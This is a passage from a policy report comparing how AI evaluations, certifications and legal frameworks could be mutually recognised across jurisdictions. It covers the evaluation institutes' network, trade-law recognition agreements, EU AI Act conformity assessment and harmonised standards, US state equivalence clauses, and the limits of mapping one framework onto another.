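Canada and Kenya already rely, in a sense, on tests that others run. They received the models' answers and marked them themselves, so they reused evidence rather than recognising another institute's assessment. This may be the most practical arrangement for institutes with few staff or little computing power, as long as they get the full record and not only the score.

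### What the members now agree on

The members met again in San Diego in December 2025, with CAISI as host. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement and five open questions, which are set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed that evaluators should decide on their purpose before they start, choose settings that suit it, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They also agreed that evaluators should check results for faults, report each evaluation separately, state the main findings in plain language, say how uncertain the results are, and consider other languages and cultures.

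Much of this is ordinary scientific practice, and NIST calls the consensus preliminary. It is still worth writing down, because three leading institutes had got different scores when testing school maths because they hadn't agreed on some details beforehand.

The open questions are harder:

- Should an evaluation start from a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm?
- What should evaluators put first when money and time are short?
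- Which methods and results should they keep secret?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test a whole AI system, such as a finished product, and not only the model inside it?

The last question matters most to the hiring company, because employers buy its ranking tool, not the language model. A finding that the model is safe is little evidence that the tool ranks older applicants fairly.

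In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and released its first best-practice document. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also lists papers by individual members on three of the five questions. Singapore wrote about testing systems, France about priorities, and Canada about secrecy. Canada recommends as much openness as possible but would withhold material such as data on biological or cyber attacks. These are the views of individual institutes, not the network. Members have not published similar papers on the other two questions, theories of harm and report templates.

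*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives outside evaluators much more specific advice than the February list. It recommends always scoring models the same way, but allows the instructions to vary if the aim is to find out the best each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. On that view, the US institute was free to refine its instructions in the 2024 reading test, but nobody should compare its score with the British one as if both measured the same thing.

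The members also advise evaluators to:

- check a machine judge against human marks on a representative sample
- refine prompts on one set of questions and report results on another
- run several trials of each question and report the uncertainty
- keep full logs, with the model version, the code and all settings
- record which company served the model, because the same model can perform differently with different providers.

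The document's most useful advice for a hiring company is on choosing a measure. In its hiring example, one business may want software that misses as few strong candidates as possible, while another may want to filter out unqualified ones. Two competent evaluators could score the same tool differently because their clients wanted different things.

The document covers only automated tests of models, mostly of their capabilities. It leaves out tests of safeguards, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, as well as detailed guidance on agents and the interpretation of results. It therefore mainly covers the kind of test in the 2024 exercise, since the second exercise was about safeguards and the third about agents. The members plan to work on agents next. They leave open whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice and how to tell when a model has recognized that it is being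 tested but its output doesn't mention it.

The guidance also does not set a maximum rate of disagreement between a machine judge and people. Evaluators have to check the judge, but they decide for themselves whether it is good enough.

### The UK and Canada

Two members can share things that a group of ten might not. In 2024, the EU and the US planned a dialogue between their AI offices, and on 13 October 2026 the UK and Canada renewed their own 2024 partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes three areas of work.

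The two governments say they "will enhance" their arrangements for sharing information, including through the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) for sensitive reports. They will also share lessons on making their societies more resilient. They will set up regular technical exchanges about what the most advanced models can do, emerging risks and evaluation methods, and will collaborate on interoperable standards "to enable recognition" and wide use of suitable security practices.

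The wording on joint testing is weaker. The two sides are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. "Recognition" applies to security practices, not test results, and the announcement mentions no duty for either institute to accept the other's findings.

The secure channels could still be the most valuable part of the partnership. Some results, such as a method for getting a model to help with a cyberattack, are too dangerous to publish, but another institute needs them to check the conclusion. Staff exchanges might also help, since Canada has no documented runs in the network's exercises. The partnership changes nothing directly for the hiring company, because a bias test that satisfied an authority in Ottawa would have no special standing in London.

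### Before one finding could replace another

The institutes would first need common protocols for the tests that governments care about most. Each protocol would have to fix the questions, translations, tools, length limits and scoring rules in advance. Some tests would have to stay secret, because developers might otherwise train their models on the questions. The institutes would have to share these tests and trust one another to protect them. The July document is a start, but it offers principles for designing a protocol rather than one that every member has agreed to run.

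The institutes would also need to test the same version of the same model. This was easy with Llama-3.1, which anyone can download. With a closed model, the developer decides who gets access and can update the model between tests. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that large AI companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations. Two institutes would need more specific access, with identical copies of the model, the same safeguards switched on or off, and permission to compare their logs.

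The third requirement is to know how large the measurement error is. In the Japanese tests, the machine judge missed 49% of the unacceptable answers from one model and 63% from the other, so no single correction to its figures would work for both. Errors this large could change a decision. If a regulator allowed no more than 15% unacceptable answers, the first model would have passed on the judge's figure of 10% but failed on the human markers' figure of 20%. The institutes would have to agree on how much error to accept, and to use human markers where a judge exceeds that limit.

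Better science would not give authorities a legal basis for relying on another institute's tests. Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, expects that even when evaluations are mature, some jurisdictions may require them while others leave them voluntary. The EU comes closest to linking the network's methods to a legal duty, because its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible. But the code does not make another institute's result sufficient. A law or an agreement would have to do that by specifying which institutes count, which findings an authority must accept, and who is responsible if a finding is wrong. Trade law already has such arrangements for bodies that test ordinary products.

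## What would legally binding recognition require?

Governments already rely on each other's work in three legally binding ways. A regulator can accept a foreign body's tests while keeping its own rules, accept products made under another country's rules, or decide on its own that another country's law is good enough. All three have long been used in trade and data protection law, with some expensive failures.

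### Foreign tests, domestic rules

The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in May 1998 to spare exporters a second round of testing. An American laboratory could check a radio against European requirements, and European authorities would accept its certificate. European laboratories could do the same for the American market. The general clauses in *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement* state that the agreement does not entail "mutual acceptance of standards or technical regulations", so a product sold in both markets still had to meet both sets of rules.

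The full text, NIST's *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998), has annexes for six sectors. Three of them came into operation as planned.

| Sector | In operation? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Yes | Both sides already used private laboratories |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another) | Yes | Both sides already used private laboratories |
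| Recreational craft | Yes | A small sector in which regulators had little to give up |
| Electrical safety | No | The US workplace safety agency insisted on evaluating each laboratory itself |
| Medical devices | No | The two sides never finished confirming that their assessors were equivalent |
| Inspections of medicine factories | Only from 2017, under a new annex | The US regulator had not finished judging Europe's inspectorates |

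In telecommunications, each government proposed laboratories it considered competent, and a joint committee listed them. USTR's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* shows the committee doing this for telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility. Once a laboratory was listed, the other side had to accept its work.

The electrical safety part of the agreement failed because the two sides disagreed over who could approve laboratories. The EU expected the United States to accept laboratories that European governments had approved. The American agency, OSHA, would not give up its existing procedure for approving laboratories, so a European laboratory gained almost nothing from the agreement.

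The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had even more to give up, because it relied heavily on its own inspectors. According to the Federal Register (1998), the medical devices annex covered inspection reports on manufacturers' quality systems and certain product evaluations. The two sides first had to go through a confidence-building period, in which officials studied each other's assessors. A joint progress report by the FDA and its partners covers the year to December 2002, more than four years after the signing, and the annex never came into full operation.

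The US and the EU needed about two decades to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, although both had carried out such inspections for years and their rules were already similar. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clearer power to rely on foreign inspections, and from 2014 its staff observed audits of European inspectorates. A new annex took effect in November 2017. The FDA then approved the inspectorates country by country and finished the last of the EU's 28 members in July 2019. Testing AI systems is a much younger practice, with less settled methods.

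### Accepting another country's rules

A company can often sell a product throughout the EU if it is legal in one member state. This principle comes from a 1979 judgment about Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur. Germany required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25% alcohol, and the French drink had only 15% to 20%, so an importer challenged the rule.

Germany argued, among other things, that weak liqueurs could get people used to drinking. The European Court of Justice rejected this because Germans could already buy many other weak drinks, and it held that a label stating the alcohol content would protect consumers well enough. A product lawfully made and sold in one member state should normally be allowed into the others. A country can still refuse it, but must justify the refusal on grounds such as public health or consumer protection.

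This spares the producer much more than the 1998 agreement did, because the French distiller did not have to make a stronger liqueur for Germany. It also depends on institutions that few pairs of countries have. France and Germany had signed a treaty banning trade barriers between them, and both had to obey a common court that could overrule their legislators. The United States and Singapore, which declared their voluntary AI frameworks interoperable in 2023, have no such court.

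The Cassis principle also applies mainly where the EU has no common rules. The EU has common rules for hiring software, so a company could not avoid them by first selling its product in the member state most relaxed about AI.

### Deciding alone

An equivalence decision does not require a treaty. For example, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries, but the European Commission can lift the restriction for a country that protects data adequately. The Commission looks at the country's law, courts and data protection authority, and at its security services' access to data. The Court of Justice has interpreted "adequate" as "essentially equivalent", so the foreign law may be worded differently if it protects people about as well in practice.

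Japan has had such a decision since 2019. If the company that sells hiring software stored French applicants' CVs there, it would need no special contract to send them. Japan first had to adopt supplementary rules for European data, so even a one-sided finding can involve a good deal of negotiation. Japan also made a reciprocal finding about the EU.

The American decisions have been less stable. The Court of Justice struck down the first in 2015 and the second in 2020, mainly because US intelligence agencies had wide access to data and Europeans had too few means of redress. More than 5,000 companies were using the second when it was struck down, and they lost their legal basis for transferring data that day, regardless of their own conduct. The Commission adopted a third decision in July 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025.

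An equivalence decision appeals to regulators because they can withdraw it without anyone's consent. This is a drawback for companies, which may have built their products around the decision.

### What a regulator needs first

In all these cases, the authority had binding rules to refer to. A laboratory could certify that a radio met European law because the law set requirements a radio could fail. Data protection authorities in Japan can act against a company that breaks the law there. A voluntary AI framework usually has neither requirements that a product can fail nor an authority that enforces them. AI Verify has no pass mark and NIST issues no certificate, so a European authority would have no finding of compliance to accept. NIST also does not act against a company that applies only part of its framework.

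A framework that companies join voluntarily can still be legally binding. American companies, for example, choose whether to join the current data transfer arrangement with the EU. Those that join publicly promise to follow its principles and renew the promise every year, and US authorities can take action against a company that breaks it. A government could in principle treat a public commitment to an AI framework the same way. It would first have to rewrite much of the framework, because advice such as building a culture that takes risk seriously is hard to enforce.

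The authority also needs **assessors it trusts**, and the 1998 agreement failed mostly on this point. To build that trust, someone has to check the foreign assessors' qualifications, watch them work and check again later. It also helps if the authority has experienced assessors of its own to compare them with. The EU is still short of experienced assessors for AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives the delay in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

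Every arrangement needs to let its parties stop recognizing each other's certificates. The US regulations that put parts of the 1998 agreement into effect, reproduced in Chan Robles' *Title 21*, have separate sections on preserving regulatory authority, suspending recognition and ending the agreement. Without such provisions, a regulator that found a foreign laboratory certifying dangerous products would have to keep accepting its certificates.

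Recognition can also lapse because one side changes its law. Switzerland and the EU had recognised each other's assessments of medical devices for years. In May 2021 new EU rules on devices took effect, and the EU declined to update the agreement while wider talks with Switzerland were failing. Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint representatives in the EU and change their labels, although their products had not changed. AI rules change faster than medical device rules. The EU amended its AI Act before most of the duties for high-risk systems had begun, and Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect.

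Finally, **someone has to be liable** when an assessment is wrong, and settling who is can be difficult even within the EU. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from TÜV Rheinland, the German body that had certified its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifying body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, though it had to act on signs of a problem. The court also held that national law determined whether patients could claim damages from the body. French courts later held TÜV Rheinland liable.

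An applicant in Lyon whom the hiring software wrongly rejected would face a similar question about an assessor in Singapore, and might also have to sue abroad. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring assessors approved under it to carry liability insurance and providers of high-risk systems outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. A recognition agreement would have to offer comparable protections.

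### Which AI systems need an outside assessor?

Under *Article 39* of the EU AI Act, a body in a country outside the EU may do the work of a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a member state, if the EU has concluded an agreement with that country. The body must also meet the Act's requirements for assessors, such as independence and competence, or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance".

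As in the 1998 model, the foreign body would assess a product against the AI Act, not its own country's law. The Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* prints beside the provision, links the provision to the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. It favours recognising competent assessors wherever they are and encourages the Commission to pursue agreements with other countries. As of early December 2026, no such agreement appears to cover assessments under the AI Act. The EU has mutual recognition agreements for other products with several countries, including Australia, Japan and the United States, but a laboratory listed to assess radios is not automatically recognised to assess AI.

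A foreign laboratory has other ways to take part. Its parent company can set up a subsidiary in the EU and apply for approval there, or a European notified body can hire the laboratory for particular tests. The second option is a form of evidence reuse, and it settles the question of liability because the notified body takes full responsibility for the result.

An agreement under Article 39 would make almost no difference to the hiring company, because its software doesn't need an outside assessor. The European Commission's *Article 43* explains that providers assess their own systems for the high-risk uses in points 2 to 8 of the Act's Annex III, which include employment. In Annex III, only biometric systems, under point 1, may need a notified body. AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, follows the procedure for those products.

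| AI system | Who assesses it | Could a foreign assessor be useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider | No |
| Biometric system that fully applies designated standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Only if the provider wants one |
| Biometric system that does not | A notified body | Yes |
| Biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities, where outside assessment applies | A public supervisory authority | No |
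| AI in a medical device, lift or similar product | Depends on the law for that product | Yes, if that law requires an outside assessor |

The hiring company will therefore check its own quality management system, compare its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and declare that the product conforms. No European assessor has to approve the software before sale, so there is no approval for a foreign assessor to give instead. A supervisory authority may still investigate later, and the company could then offer its New York bias audit as evidence.

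The EU doesn't require outside certification for most of the uses in Annex III, which weakens the common assumption in discussions of interoperability that duplicate certification is the main cost. The company's costs come from the requirements themselves, and only recognition of rules would reduce them much. The Commission can extend outside assessment to points 2 to 8 of Annex III, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors. If it did so for employment, an agreement on foreign assessors would immediately become valuable to the hiring company.

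The AI Act does not let the Commission declare a foreign AI law equivalent, as the GDPR does for data protection law, but it now allows something similar for the EU's own laws. Under the July amendments, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product safety law already protects people at least as well as a particular requirement in the AI Act, so that the requirement can be limited for those products. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, limiting a requirement must not reduce the overall protection the Act provides. Similarly, a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act already counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

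The EU accepts that two differently written laws can achieve the same result, and is willing to give that judgement legal effect. But it controls both laws and its own courts interpret them, which would not be true of a law from Colorado or Korea.

### The dates and the standards

The 2 December 2027 start date for hiring software applies to every use in Annex III. The duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. Software already on the EU market before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but software intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if its design stays the same. The hiring company could therefore sell its current version to private employers for some time without meeting the new requirements, though a product based on machine learning may not stay unchanged for long.

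The EU postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late. These standards matter to foreign companies because following them can earn a presumption of conformity, a legal benefit that requires no international agreement. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption applies only once the EU has published the harmonised standard's reference in its Official Journal, and only for the requirements the standard covers. It applies wherever the provider is based, so a company in Singapore that follows the standard gets the same benefit as one in Munich.

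The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write the standards at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the substance of each finished standard and submits it for publication in the Official Journal only if it accurately reflects the Act. A standard therefore needs a public authority's approval before it can create a presumption of conformity, and a standards body in another country cannot create one by publishing a mapping.

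One standard, EN 18286, has passed this stage. It covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced it five days later as the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI. The other standards in the series are still in development.

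The first standard covers only part of what the hiring company has to do. With it, the company can organise its design controls, records and responsibilities in a way authorities should accept. It would still need to work out for itself what training data is suitable for ranking applicants and how accurate the ranking must be. Article 40(1) also ties the presumption for high-risk systems to the requirements in one section of the Act, but the duty to have a quality management system is in the next section. The July amendments refer to a presumption covering both sections, and the Commission evidently intends one, but a company might have to argue for that reading in court.

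A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, because the EU has not designated that standard under the Act. A certified company can reuse many of its procedures, but it would have to check them against EN 18286. The differences may be small in some areas, but the company would still have to prove that it had addressed them.

The missing standards also affect how many companies need an outside assessor. A provider of biometric software can assess itself only if it applies designated standards, or specifications from the Commission, that cover the Act's requirements. If the rest of the series is not ready by December 2027 and the Commission has not issued specifications, these providers will have to use notified bodies. A shortage of European assessors might then give the EU a practical reason to seek agreements with other countries.

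On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how the standards are written. The concern is reasonable, since a technical committee that decides how to measure bias also decides, in practice, what most companies will do to comply with the law.

### American states and federal standards

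Three American states have written a form of equivalence decision into their AI laws. California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers, meaning companies that build the most powerful AI models. Each law allows a developer to follow a federal standard in place of certain state requirements. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a law firm's comparison, describes a procedure with three steps:

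1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.
2. A developer files a declaration that it intends to follow the designated federal standard instead of the corresponding state requirements.
3. The state treats the developer as complying with those requirements for as long as it complies with the federal standard.

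If the developer then breaks the federal standard, it also breaks state law. This arrangement addresses most of the problems that make voluntary frameworks hard to recognise, because the state has chosen the standard after comparing it with its own, the developer has accepted it in writing, and the state can punish a breach. The agency may designate guidance as well as law, so a document that is voluntary for everyone else could become binding on a developer that files the declaration.

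The California law also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services, which makes the designation, to revoke it if the federal standard no longer qualifies, and it lets a developer return to the state rules. A weaker federal standard would therefore not automatically weaken California's protections, provided that the agency notices and acts.

The laws differ in what a federal standard can replace. In California and New York, the clause covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents, such as a model causing serious harm. The Illinois clause also covers the developer's framework for managing severe risks and the requirement for an independent audit.

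| State | Incident reporting | Risk framework | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | No | No |
| New York | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Incident reporting is the easiest of these to compare, because an official can check which events count, what the report must contain and how soon it is due. Even so, the states could reach different conclusions about the same federal standard. California generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. A federal deadline of ten days would be stricter than California's but much looser than New York's, so a developer might be able to use the federal standard in California but not in New York.

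Illinois officials would have the harder task of deciding whether two frameworks for managing severe risks are substantially equivalent, a judgement the OECD deliberately avoided in its tables for companies. A federal framework might require the same steps but let developers set looser limits on acceptable risk. The Illinois agency would have to decide whether that was close enough, and its decision would determine which rules a developer had to follow.

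The clauses could also leave a state less informed. California can designate a federal reporting system even if developers using it do not have to report to the state. State officials would then depend on a federal agency to pass on the information, and might not learn of a breach they have the power to punish. An agreement between two countries would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse because incident reports can contain trade secrets and security information.

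Morrison Foerster argues that the clauses may also protect the state laws. If Congress passes an AI law without saying whether it overrides state law, a court may have to decide whether the two conflict, and a state that already accepts federal compliance can argue that they don't. This seems plausible for the duties the clauses cover, but it would not help against a federal law that expressly overrides state law.

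As of early December 2026, no state appears to have designated a federal standard, and few candidates exist. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law when Morrison Foerster published its comparison in September. NIST's framework is federal guidance, but it would be a poor candidate in California or New York because it sets no deadline for reporting incidents.

The clauses do not cover foreign standards, so a developer that reports incidents under EU law cannot use them to comply with California law. A legislature could extend the same procedure to foreign law, but its agency would have to track changes to EU or South Korean law. The clauses do not help the hiring company either way, because it does not build frontier models.

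## Can mapping substitute for harmonised rules?

Producing a mapping is much easier than agreeing on binding recognition. If mappings could provide most of what companies and regulators want, governments could keep their different laws and avoid the negotiations.

Some people who work on AI governance think mapping is enough. Others want common technical standards, even if laws continue to differ. A third group wants common binding rules, at least for the most serious risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or that its developer can no longer control. Each position is strongest for a different kind of requirement.

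### The case for mapping alone

Frameworks already require similar work. The OECD found a common process in all the frameworks it compared, and *SCITUS* (2026), which adapts NIST's framework for Canada, reports a similar overlap among rules within one country. *SCITUS* maps 127 requirements from five jurisdictions. The federal, Ontario, Quebec and Alberta rules use different legal terms and require different documents, but all of them address governance structures, risk assessment, transparency, accountability, fairness and recourse. An organisation can therefore use one control, such as an AI governance committee, to help meet several sets of rules.

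*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion at the Forum for Cooperation on AI in April 2026. Participants thought that regimes differ mostly in language and infrastructure, and much less in their goals. If they are right, making the wording identical would gain little, and negotiators would probably settle on what the least willing country could accept. Participants warned of this risk, and wanted jurisdictions to be free to set a higher bar and share evidence of what works.

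One participant objected to the word "interoperability". The participant argued that computer systems need to be interoperable because they exchange information, but laws only need to be compatible, meaning that different rules can coexist. Using the word for laws may lead people to mistake a political choice, such as how much bias to tolerate, for a technical fault that needs fixing. On this view, a mapping between two legal systems is enough if both are sound.

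The discussion also produced a much stronger claim, that mapping a national framework to NIST's framework, the G7 code and ISO/IEC 42001 would show companies that complying with one "largely satisfies the others". The summary gives no figures to support this. *SCITUS* doesn't settle it either, because its requirements match "when abstracted to appropriate levels", and the OECD's four very general steps have the same problem. For instance, two laws may both call for accountability while only one requires a named executive to sign off each system.

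### What survives a chain of mappings

Companies will often want to match one framework to another when no direct mapping exists, so they will go through a third framework. This loses some of the matches, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose frameworks A, B and C have ten requirements each. Seven of A's requirements match seven of B's one-to-one, and seven of B's match seven of C's. Both mappings show 70% agreement, so the hiring company might expect to have met about 70% of C's requirements by complying with A.

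Suppose B's requirements are numbered 1 to 10 and A matches numbers 1 to 7. If C matches the same seven, all of them have a counterpart in both A and C. If C instead matches numbers 4 to 10, only numbers 4 to 7 do. The company might therefore meet anywhere from four to seven of C's requirements, but the two mappings guarantee only four, or 40%.

| B's requirement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
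|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched in A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Matched in C (worst case) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carries through | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The guaranteed number of matches between A and C is the sum of their matches with B minus B's total number of requirements, here 7 + 7 − 10 = 4. With nine matches each it would be eight, and with five each it would be zero. The number falls as the chain gets longer. If seven of C's ten requirements match a fourth framework, D, the company can be sure of only one match between A and D.

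A chain of mappings can also understate the overlap between A and C. In the worst case above, each has three requirements with no counterpart in B. These might match one another, but only a direct comparison would show that. Singapore has mapped AI Verify directly to both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, so a company using AI Verify can compare it with the ISO standard without going through NIST's framework.

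However, the number of direct mappings grows quickly as frameworks are added. The OECD's due diligence tables relate about 20 frameworks to one central text, which takes about 20 comparisons. Comparing every framework with every other would take about 190, and each comparison would need checking whenever either document changed. This is a good reason to use a central text, but two frameworks that both map to it don't necessarily match each other.

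The example also assumes that matched requirements are identical, but real ones usually aren't. Framework A might require a written plan for testing bias, B might require running the tests, and C might require an independent auditor to run them. Someone could reasonably record a partial match between A and B, and another between B and C, but a company that meets A by writing a plan would still be far from meeting C.

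### The same topic, a different rule

Even a direct, careful mapping can pair two provisions that cover the same topic but impose different requirements. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides real examples. It covers rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many kinds of task, in 19 countries and territories and the EU. None of the 20 jurisdictions has a developer at the technical frontier. Five researchers read the legal texts provision by provision in June and July 2026, used an AI model to help extract the wording, and asked outside experts to check the results. They also recorded 205 cases in which a full search found no rule on a subject.

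**Thresholds** for similar rules can differ by a large factor. The EU and South Korea both put extra duties on developers of very powerful models, and both use the amount of computation used in training as a test. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the developer can contest this. Korea's threshold is 10^26, ten times higher, and a model must also be state of the art and pass a severity test. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face none of Korea's extra duties, but would face the EU's unless it successfully contested the presumption. A mapping could correctly pair the two provisions by subject, but a developer could not use it to infer that being exempt in Korea made it exempt in the EU.

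The **assessor** may also differ. Schwab and colleagues found provisions on evaluating or verifying AI in 17 jurisdictions, counting Dubai's financial centre separately. In 11 of them, most of these provisions leave the work to the party whose model or system is being evaluated. A row labelled "evaluation" in a mapping can therefore pair a company's check of its own product with an outside audit. NIST's voluntary framework and New York's law on hiring tools differ in the same way.

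Mappings seldom record the penalty for breaking a rule. Schwab and colleagues found 27 operative provisions on reporting serious incidents, but only three state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Many specify only which body to report to. A company that missed a deadline under one of the three could face sanctions, while under most of the others it would be hard to show that the company had done anything wrong.

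The difference may also lie in who pays after an accident. Chin and colleagues found that the UK, South Korea, China and Singapore all include accountability among their principles for AI, but each applies a different liability rule to self-driving cars. China presumes that the car's operator is liable. In Singapore, the injured person relies on the ordinary law of negligence, backed by compulsory insurance. South Korea makes the operator primarily responsible but allows claims against a manufacturer or software supplier whose defective product contributed to the accident. In the UK, liability shifts to the system's operator or manufacturer while the car is driving itself. A carmaker could therefore meet the accountability principle in all four countries but owe very different sums after the same crash.

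### Where comparative studies find agreement

Schwab and colleagues conclude that jurisdictions' provisions have converged in form but differ in legal force. Eleven of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions covering all four areas examined, which are assessing systemic risk, evaluating systems, prohibiting certain uses and reporting serious incidents. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision in force, while the EU and Brazil account for 44 of the 85 binding provisions. A table comparing Japan with the EU would have entries in most rows, but a company could ignore all 25 of Japan's provisions without breaking the law because none of them is binding.

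The data in this working paper are still being revised. Its findings show that governments can agree on which subjects matter long before they agree to require anything. The findings concern rules for general-purpose AI, so they don't show how closely countries agree on hiring software.

In the study by Chin and colleagues, by contrast, teams with researchers in the four countries described their own countries' rules for self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data. Chin and colleagues then compared these accounts under seven headings, including objectives, binding measures and technical standards. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, funded the study.

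The four countries agree most closely on vehicles. All four align at least some of their rules with the UN's vehicle regulations, including those on automated lane-keeping and cybersecurity. The UK follows ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of cars, and China has adopted an equivalent national standard. In education, cooperation mostly concerns children's data and joint research, and the study recommends developing dedicated standards. The countries seem to agree most where an international body had already written detailed requirements, which favours common standards more than mapping.

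The study is less helpful on how well any of these arrangements work. It counts an instrument as "effective" if most of the four countries have adopted it or if it complements another instrument. These criteria measure popularity and fit, not whether companies saved money or anyone was safer.

A third project, *Decoding AI Governance*, which Partnership on AI published with Microsoft, maps the connections between governance documents. It places laws, standards and declarations on a grid. One axis runs from abstract statements of values to technical detail, and the other lists subjects such as transparency and safety, taken from the OECD's AI principles and NIST's framework. An "anchor" is a document that others build on, and a "hook" is one that builds on an anchor. The HAIP reporting framework can be both an anchor for more detailed work on identifying risks and a hook where it connects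 to the EU AI Act's transparency duties.

Tanner and colleagues report that the number of layers on the first axis grew from eight to 15 between 2020 and 2025. The project's conclusion is that AI governance can be coherent without converging, as long as the documents connect well. The grid is useful for finding subjects with many laws and no technical standards, or the reverse. It can't confirm that complying with one document largely satisfies another, because it records documents' positions and links, not how much of one document's requirements another covers. Partnership on AI describes the grid as a first draft and "far from exhaustive". Participants in the April discussion warned that calling too many documents anchors would make the label useless.

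### Common standards beneath different laws

Supporters of common technical standards accept that countries will keep disagreeing about how much risk is acceptable, but they want companies to describe and measure risk the same way everywhere. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) make this case in detail in *Position*, a paper for a leading machine learning conference. Under this approach, laws would set the acceptable level of risk, and standards such as ISO's would set how companies show that they meet it.

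Their main proposal is a "risk manifest", a structured, machine-readable file that accompanies an AI system. In it, a company records the system's purpose, where its data came from, how it performed in tests, how it treats different groups, how much energy it uses and how the company monitors it. Each part corresponds to a type of obligation in the EU AI Act and to one or more of NIST's four functions.

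The detailed example is an imaginary tool that screens CVs. The maker tested it on 50,000 records, and the lowest ratio between selection rates across age groups was 0.82, above the minimum of 0.80. This means that if the tool shortlists 30% of applicants in the most successful age group, it shortlists about 25% in the least successful. An authority with a minimum of 0.80 would accept that, but one with a minimum of 0.90 would not. Each could use the same figure from the same file without changing its law. An ordinary mapping doesn't make this possible, because it shows where two documents discuss bias but contains no measurements.

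A shared file also avoids some of the losses in a chain of mappings. Framework B lost matches because it left out requirements found in A or C, perhaps in only one of them. A file that held every requirement from A and C would lose nothing. It would be longer, with 16 items if A and C each had ten requirements and shared only four. The company would still have to do all the work behind those items, but it would avoid repeated reporting.

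The proposal is weaker on what companies have to measure. Researchers define fairness in several incompatible ways. One definition compares how often the tool selects people from each group, and another compares how often it selects the qualified people in each group. Wasi and colleagues let each company choose, but it must report at least one overall measure of fairness and one broken down by group, and explain its choice. Two companies could therefore file complete manifests with fairness results that nobody can compare, and an authority whose law uses a third definition would have to ask for another test. To get the full benefit, countries would have to agree on a list of measures that every company reports, which is a modest form of harmonisation.

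Wasi and colleagues also note that a digital signature can prove that nobody altered the figures after signing, but not that they were produced honestly. A seller could test its software only on applicants the software handles well. Outside assessors would have to repeat the tests on the same data, so the authorities would again need foreign assessors they trust, which is the hardest condition to meet in existing recognition agreements.

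Wasi and colleagues expect adoption of the manifest file to begin with public buyers demanding it. They point to software bills of materials, lists of the components in a piece of software, which spread after the US government began to require them from suppliers. They expect large public buyers to require manifests within one or two years and the main cloud companies to settle on one format after about three. ISO and IEC might formally adopt it after four or five. This seems optimistic, since by their own account ISO 27001, the information security standard, took roughly a decade to become widespread among large companies.

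ISO 27001 is an imperfect model in another way, as the paper acknowledges. Many companies use it to organise the security work the GDPR requires, but it covers how a company manages information, whereas a manifest has to describe how a product behaves. The product may behave differently next month, with new applicants or a new version of the model inside it.

### What other industries' standards needed

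The Montreal research centre that published *Aiming for AI Interoperability* looked for lessons in four other fields. CEIMIA's *Policy Brief* summarises them.

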